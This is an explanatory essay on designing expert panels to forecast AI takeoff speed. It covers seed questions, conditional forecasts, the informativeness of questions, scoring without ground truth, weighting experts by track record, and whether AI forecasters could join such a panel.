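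Returns to research are harder to turn into a question, but METR's experiment with NanoGPT suggests one. The organisers would give the best publicly available AI agent $2,000 to speed up the training of a small model, then start again with $4,000, and repeat each test ten times. The answer would be the average gain in speed from $4,000 divided by the average gain from $2,000. A ratio of 2 would mean the second $2,000 bought as much as the first, and a ratio of 1 would mean it bought nothing. Repeating the test with the following year's agent would show whether better AI makes up for the ideas that earlier agents have used up, although only on one small project.

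Precise rules matter most for algorithmic efficiency because forecasters differ so much about it. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament with the figures Epoch AI used in a model of AI timelines. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a range of 1.2- to 1.6-fold progress a year (0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude) and experts gave 1.4- to 1.7-fold, while Epoch AI's range was 1.6- to 4.5-fold. A year of measurements could easily distinguish 1.4-fold from threefold. But published estimates range from 1.6-fold to tenfold or more depending on what they include, so if the question didn't specify a measure, each group could find one that matched its forecast.

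Asking about the parts can also expose contradictions. Suppose algorithms and computing power each account for half of the growth in effective compute, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate. For overall progress to be three times as fast, algorithms would have to improve five times as fast (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 3). If an expert thinks a chip shortage will limit the speedup in algorithms to fourfold, overall progress can be at most 2.5 times as fast (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 = 2.5), so the expert can't consistently give a tripling a 60% chance.

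The organisers could ask each expert to estimate both the target and its parts, then point out any mismatch and let the expert change whichever answer they trust less. Calculating the target from the parts alone would be a mistake, because experts disagree about the formula that connects them.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks for a forecast on the assumption that something else happens first. In METR's pilot, the superforecasters' median chance of a tripling was 8%, or 18% if AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects. Suppose one person gives both of those forecasts and a 30% chance that AI does that well. To be consistent, this person must give a tripling a 3.7% chance if AI falls short, because 0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 3.7% = 8%.

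The same numbers show how much the person expects to learn from the projects. One measure of uncertainty about a yes/no question is its entropy, which is zero when the answer is certain and highest when the chance is 50%:

entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy of an 8% probability is 0.279. It rises to 0.471 if AI succeeds at the projects and falls to 0.159 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.471 + 0.7 × 0.159 = 0.253. The person therefore expects the result to remove about 9% of the uncertainty. For someone whose forecasts matched the experts' medians, the result would remove almost none, because those medians hardly changed with the condition.

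The Forecasting Research Institute has used this measure to search for informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change their estimate. The researchers call a diagram of these events a tree because it branches on whether each one happens. They turned the events into 75 precise questions.

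Eight superforecasters then judged the questions, spending about a minute on each. Thirteen went on to a longer survey, in which the superforecasters were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each. McCaslin and colleagues compared the results with popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

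A question can be nine times as informative as another and still not be very informative. The best 2030 question was about AI systems cutting many people off from things like their money, the vote or the internet. On average, the superforecasters expected it to remove 3.55% of their uncertainty. The best popular question would have removed 0.28%.

With only eight people, one person's opinion can also decide a question's rank. McCaslin and colleagues say that their top 2030 question benefited from one strongly positive opinion, and that every question had at least one respondent who expected to learn little or nothing from it. The quick first round also filtered questions poorly. As a check, the researchers kept two random questions from its bottom half, and one came second among the experts' 2030 questions in the longer survey. Nobody yet knows whether the respondents will change their minds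 as much as they expected.

The forecasts in that study were about extinction, which the superforecasters gave a 0.25% chance on average, so the ninefold gain may not carry over to takeoff. The method would be fairly easy to adapt, though. Interviewers could ask Ana and Ben what they would need to see by the end of 2027 to change their forecasts, and turn the answers into seed questions. The main obstacle is the work involved, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews and only one or two questions from each.

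Conditional forecasts don't show what causes what. Suppose a panel gives a tripling a higher chance if governments limit the size of training runs. That wouldn't mean the limits speed up AI, since governments are more likely to impose them when AI is already advancing quickly. To learn what experts think the limits would do, the organisers should ask for a forecast that assumes governments impose them tomorrow and nothing else changes. Nobody can score the answer, because we can't observe what happens both with and without the limits.

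### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Experts have little reason to work hard on a question if nobody will ever score their answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing good forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median answer. A forecaster who expects the other group to work carefully should expect its median to be near the truth, so the best strategy is to work out the true answer.

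*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a trial with 1,284 participants that used questions with known answers. Online participants who had to predict superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. But Lehmann notes that the participants had reason to think the superforecasters were much better at forecasting than they were. Two groups of equal skill might behave differently. After reviewing more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, Lehmann concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend using them yet.

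One danger is that the experts all settle on an easy answer. If the last panel published a median of 20%, each expert may expect the others to say 20% again, and then nobody gains by thinking further. In an experiment with a related method, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and they were less truthful than people who received a flat fee. Cheating was easier in that experiment than it would be on an annual panel, because the game was very simple and had many rounds.

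Private information causes more trouble for a takeoff panel. An employee of an AI company may have seen results that point to a 60% chance of a tripling. If the other group hasn't seen them and will probably say 20%, the employee scores better by saying 20% too. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of coming across some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This helps with facts such as those in an obscure article, but 50 outsiders are all likely to miss a company secret.

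The method also rewards shared mistakes. In 2022, superforecasters thought AI was very unlikely to reach the score it later achieved on the MATH benchmark. Anyone who predicted that score would have lost points for disagreeing with them.

The organizers could also promise a prize that depends on what really happens, paid if takeoff comes by, say, 2035. Lehmann notes that such a prize can encourage honesty even if no one is likely ever to check the answer. But people who expect an extremely fast takeoff may doubt that a few thousand dollars will matter to them afterwards.

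*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with scores for how well forecasters predict other forecasters' answers. On a takeoff panel, these scores could give experts a reason to spend time on their forecasts, but they would be a bad basis for weighting those forecasts. If three experts say 8%, 20% and 60%, and the median of the group they are predicting is 20%, the expert who said 20% gets the best score whether or not that expert understands takeoff.

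### How far should the weights move?

Suppose those three experts put the chance that AI progress will triple at 8%, 20% and 60%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is (8% + 20% + 60%) / 3, or 29%. If the organisers instead assign weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 based on the experts' records on the seed questions, it becomes 0.1 × 8% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.6 × 60%, or 43%. They could also choose weights between these two sets.

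| Distance moved from equal weights | Weights of the three experts | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 29% |
| A quarter of the way | 0.28, 0.33, 0.40 | 33% |
| Halfway | 0.22, 0.32, 0.47 | 36% |
| All the way | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 43% |

Halfway is right if there is a 50% chance that the records reflect a skill that matters for takeoff. The best forecast is 43% if they do and 29% if they don't. Since nobody knows which is true, the organisers should average the two, which gives 36%.

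Differences in scores are less likely to reflect real skill when the record is short, because luck affects them more. Even a long record on seed questions may be a poor guide to takeoff. If the organisers are 80% sure that the differences reflect real skill, and think such skill has a 40% chance of carrying over to takeoff, the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%. They should move only about a third of the way, to 34%.

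Panel designers can better estimate how well their weights for experts predict accuracy on later seed questions by setting the weights with one year's questions and testing them on the next year's. However many seed questions they use, they will learn little about how well the weights predict accuracy on takeoff speed, because every seed question resolves before takeoff.

Moving only part of the way matters more with the classical model's own weights, because the model sometimes gives one expert all the weight. If that were the expert who said 60%, the combined forecast would be 60%, while moving halfway to those weights would make it 45%.

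Before seeing the scores, the organisers should decide how much to weight the experts by track record. If the expert who said 8% had the best record, and the weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, full weighting would give 17%. Someone who already expected a slow takeoff would then be tempted to favour full weighting because the result suited their view.

### Could AI systems join the panel?

An AI system can answer thousands of seed questions, far more than any human expert has time for, so luck would affect its record much less. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best humans on ordinary questions about the near future.

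ForecastBench is an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. Metaculus runs a separate contest between its professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

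Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but some of its objections are fair. The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Some of the platform questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, could be settled from sports or climate records.

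A bigger problem for takeoff is that AI systems in the contest can see the market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price they were given, although the superforecasters' median came close, and that 442 had done worse. A system can do well by staying near the price, but there is no deep market for what happens after AI takes over AI research, so the system would have little to copy.

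Less is known about conditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best superforecasters. They hope to have a better measurement within a few months. They are also testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

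Today's AI systems have no track record on ten-year forecasts, and their record on forecasting AI is poor. Alexander says that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI had solved one by September. If AI systems make the same mistakes as people, adding them to a panel provides less evidence than adding the same number of independent forecasters. Many of them also run on the same few models, so 20 AI forecasters may amount to three or four independent opinions.

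AI forecasters would be more useful for testing the panel's design. The organisers could give hundreds of them the seed questions and see whether those that do best one month also do best the next. Metaculus's contest suggests that selection matters a lot, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while the ten best nearly drew. AI systems could also answer the same question in several wordings, or fill in every branch of a large tree. Ten yes/no events have 1,024 possible combinations, more than any human expert would be willing to work through.

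### Old questions, private data and hidden disagreement

Seed questions about AI go out of date quickly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and a test that every model passes can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. Ratios such as the gain from doubling an agent's budget last longer because they have no maximum score. The skill that a question tests can also go out of date if AI now does most of the research that people once did.

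The organisers could write new questions every few months and give old ones less weight. If 20 questions resolve each year and each question's weight halves every year, a member's record will never count for more than 40 newly resolved questions (20 + 10 + 5 + …). Members' records will therefore stay fairly short however long the panel runs, so the organisers will never have good reason to abandon equal weights entirely.

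AI companies hold much of the data that the panel would need. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists measures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, but the companies could stop publishing them at any time. If a company published its agents' success rate only when the rate had risen, the panel's rule for cancelled questions would throw out exactly the questions that a forecaster who expected no rise would have got right.

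Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Until such reporting exists, the organisers would do better to rely mostly on experiments they run themselves, even though these involve small models. They should also stop employees, who may already know the answers, from answering questions about their own company.

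A combined forecast of 36% could come from three experts who all say 36%, or from three who say 8%, 20% and 60%. A government might reasonably prepare the same way in both cases, but in the second it has more to gain from finding out who is right. The organisers should therefore publish every expert's forecast beside the combined one, without names if necessary.

Conditional questions could then help locate the disagreement. Suppose all three experts say that a tripling has a 70% chance if AI researchers can manage without much more computing power, and a 5% chance if they can't. Their overall forecasts of 8%, 20% and 60% then imply that they put the chance of researchers managing without it at about 5%, 23% and 85%. These experts disagree only about whether computing power will be a bottleneck, so the organisers should spend their money on experiments that test this.
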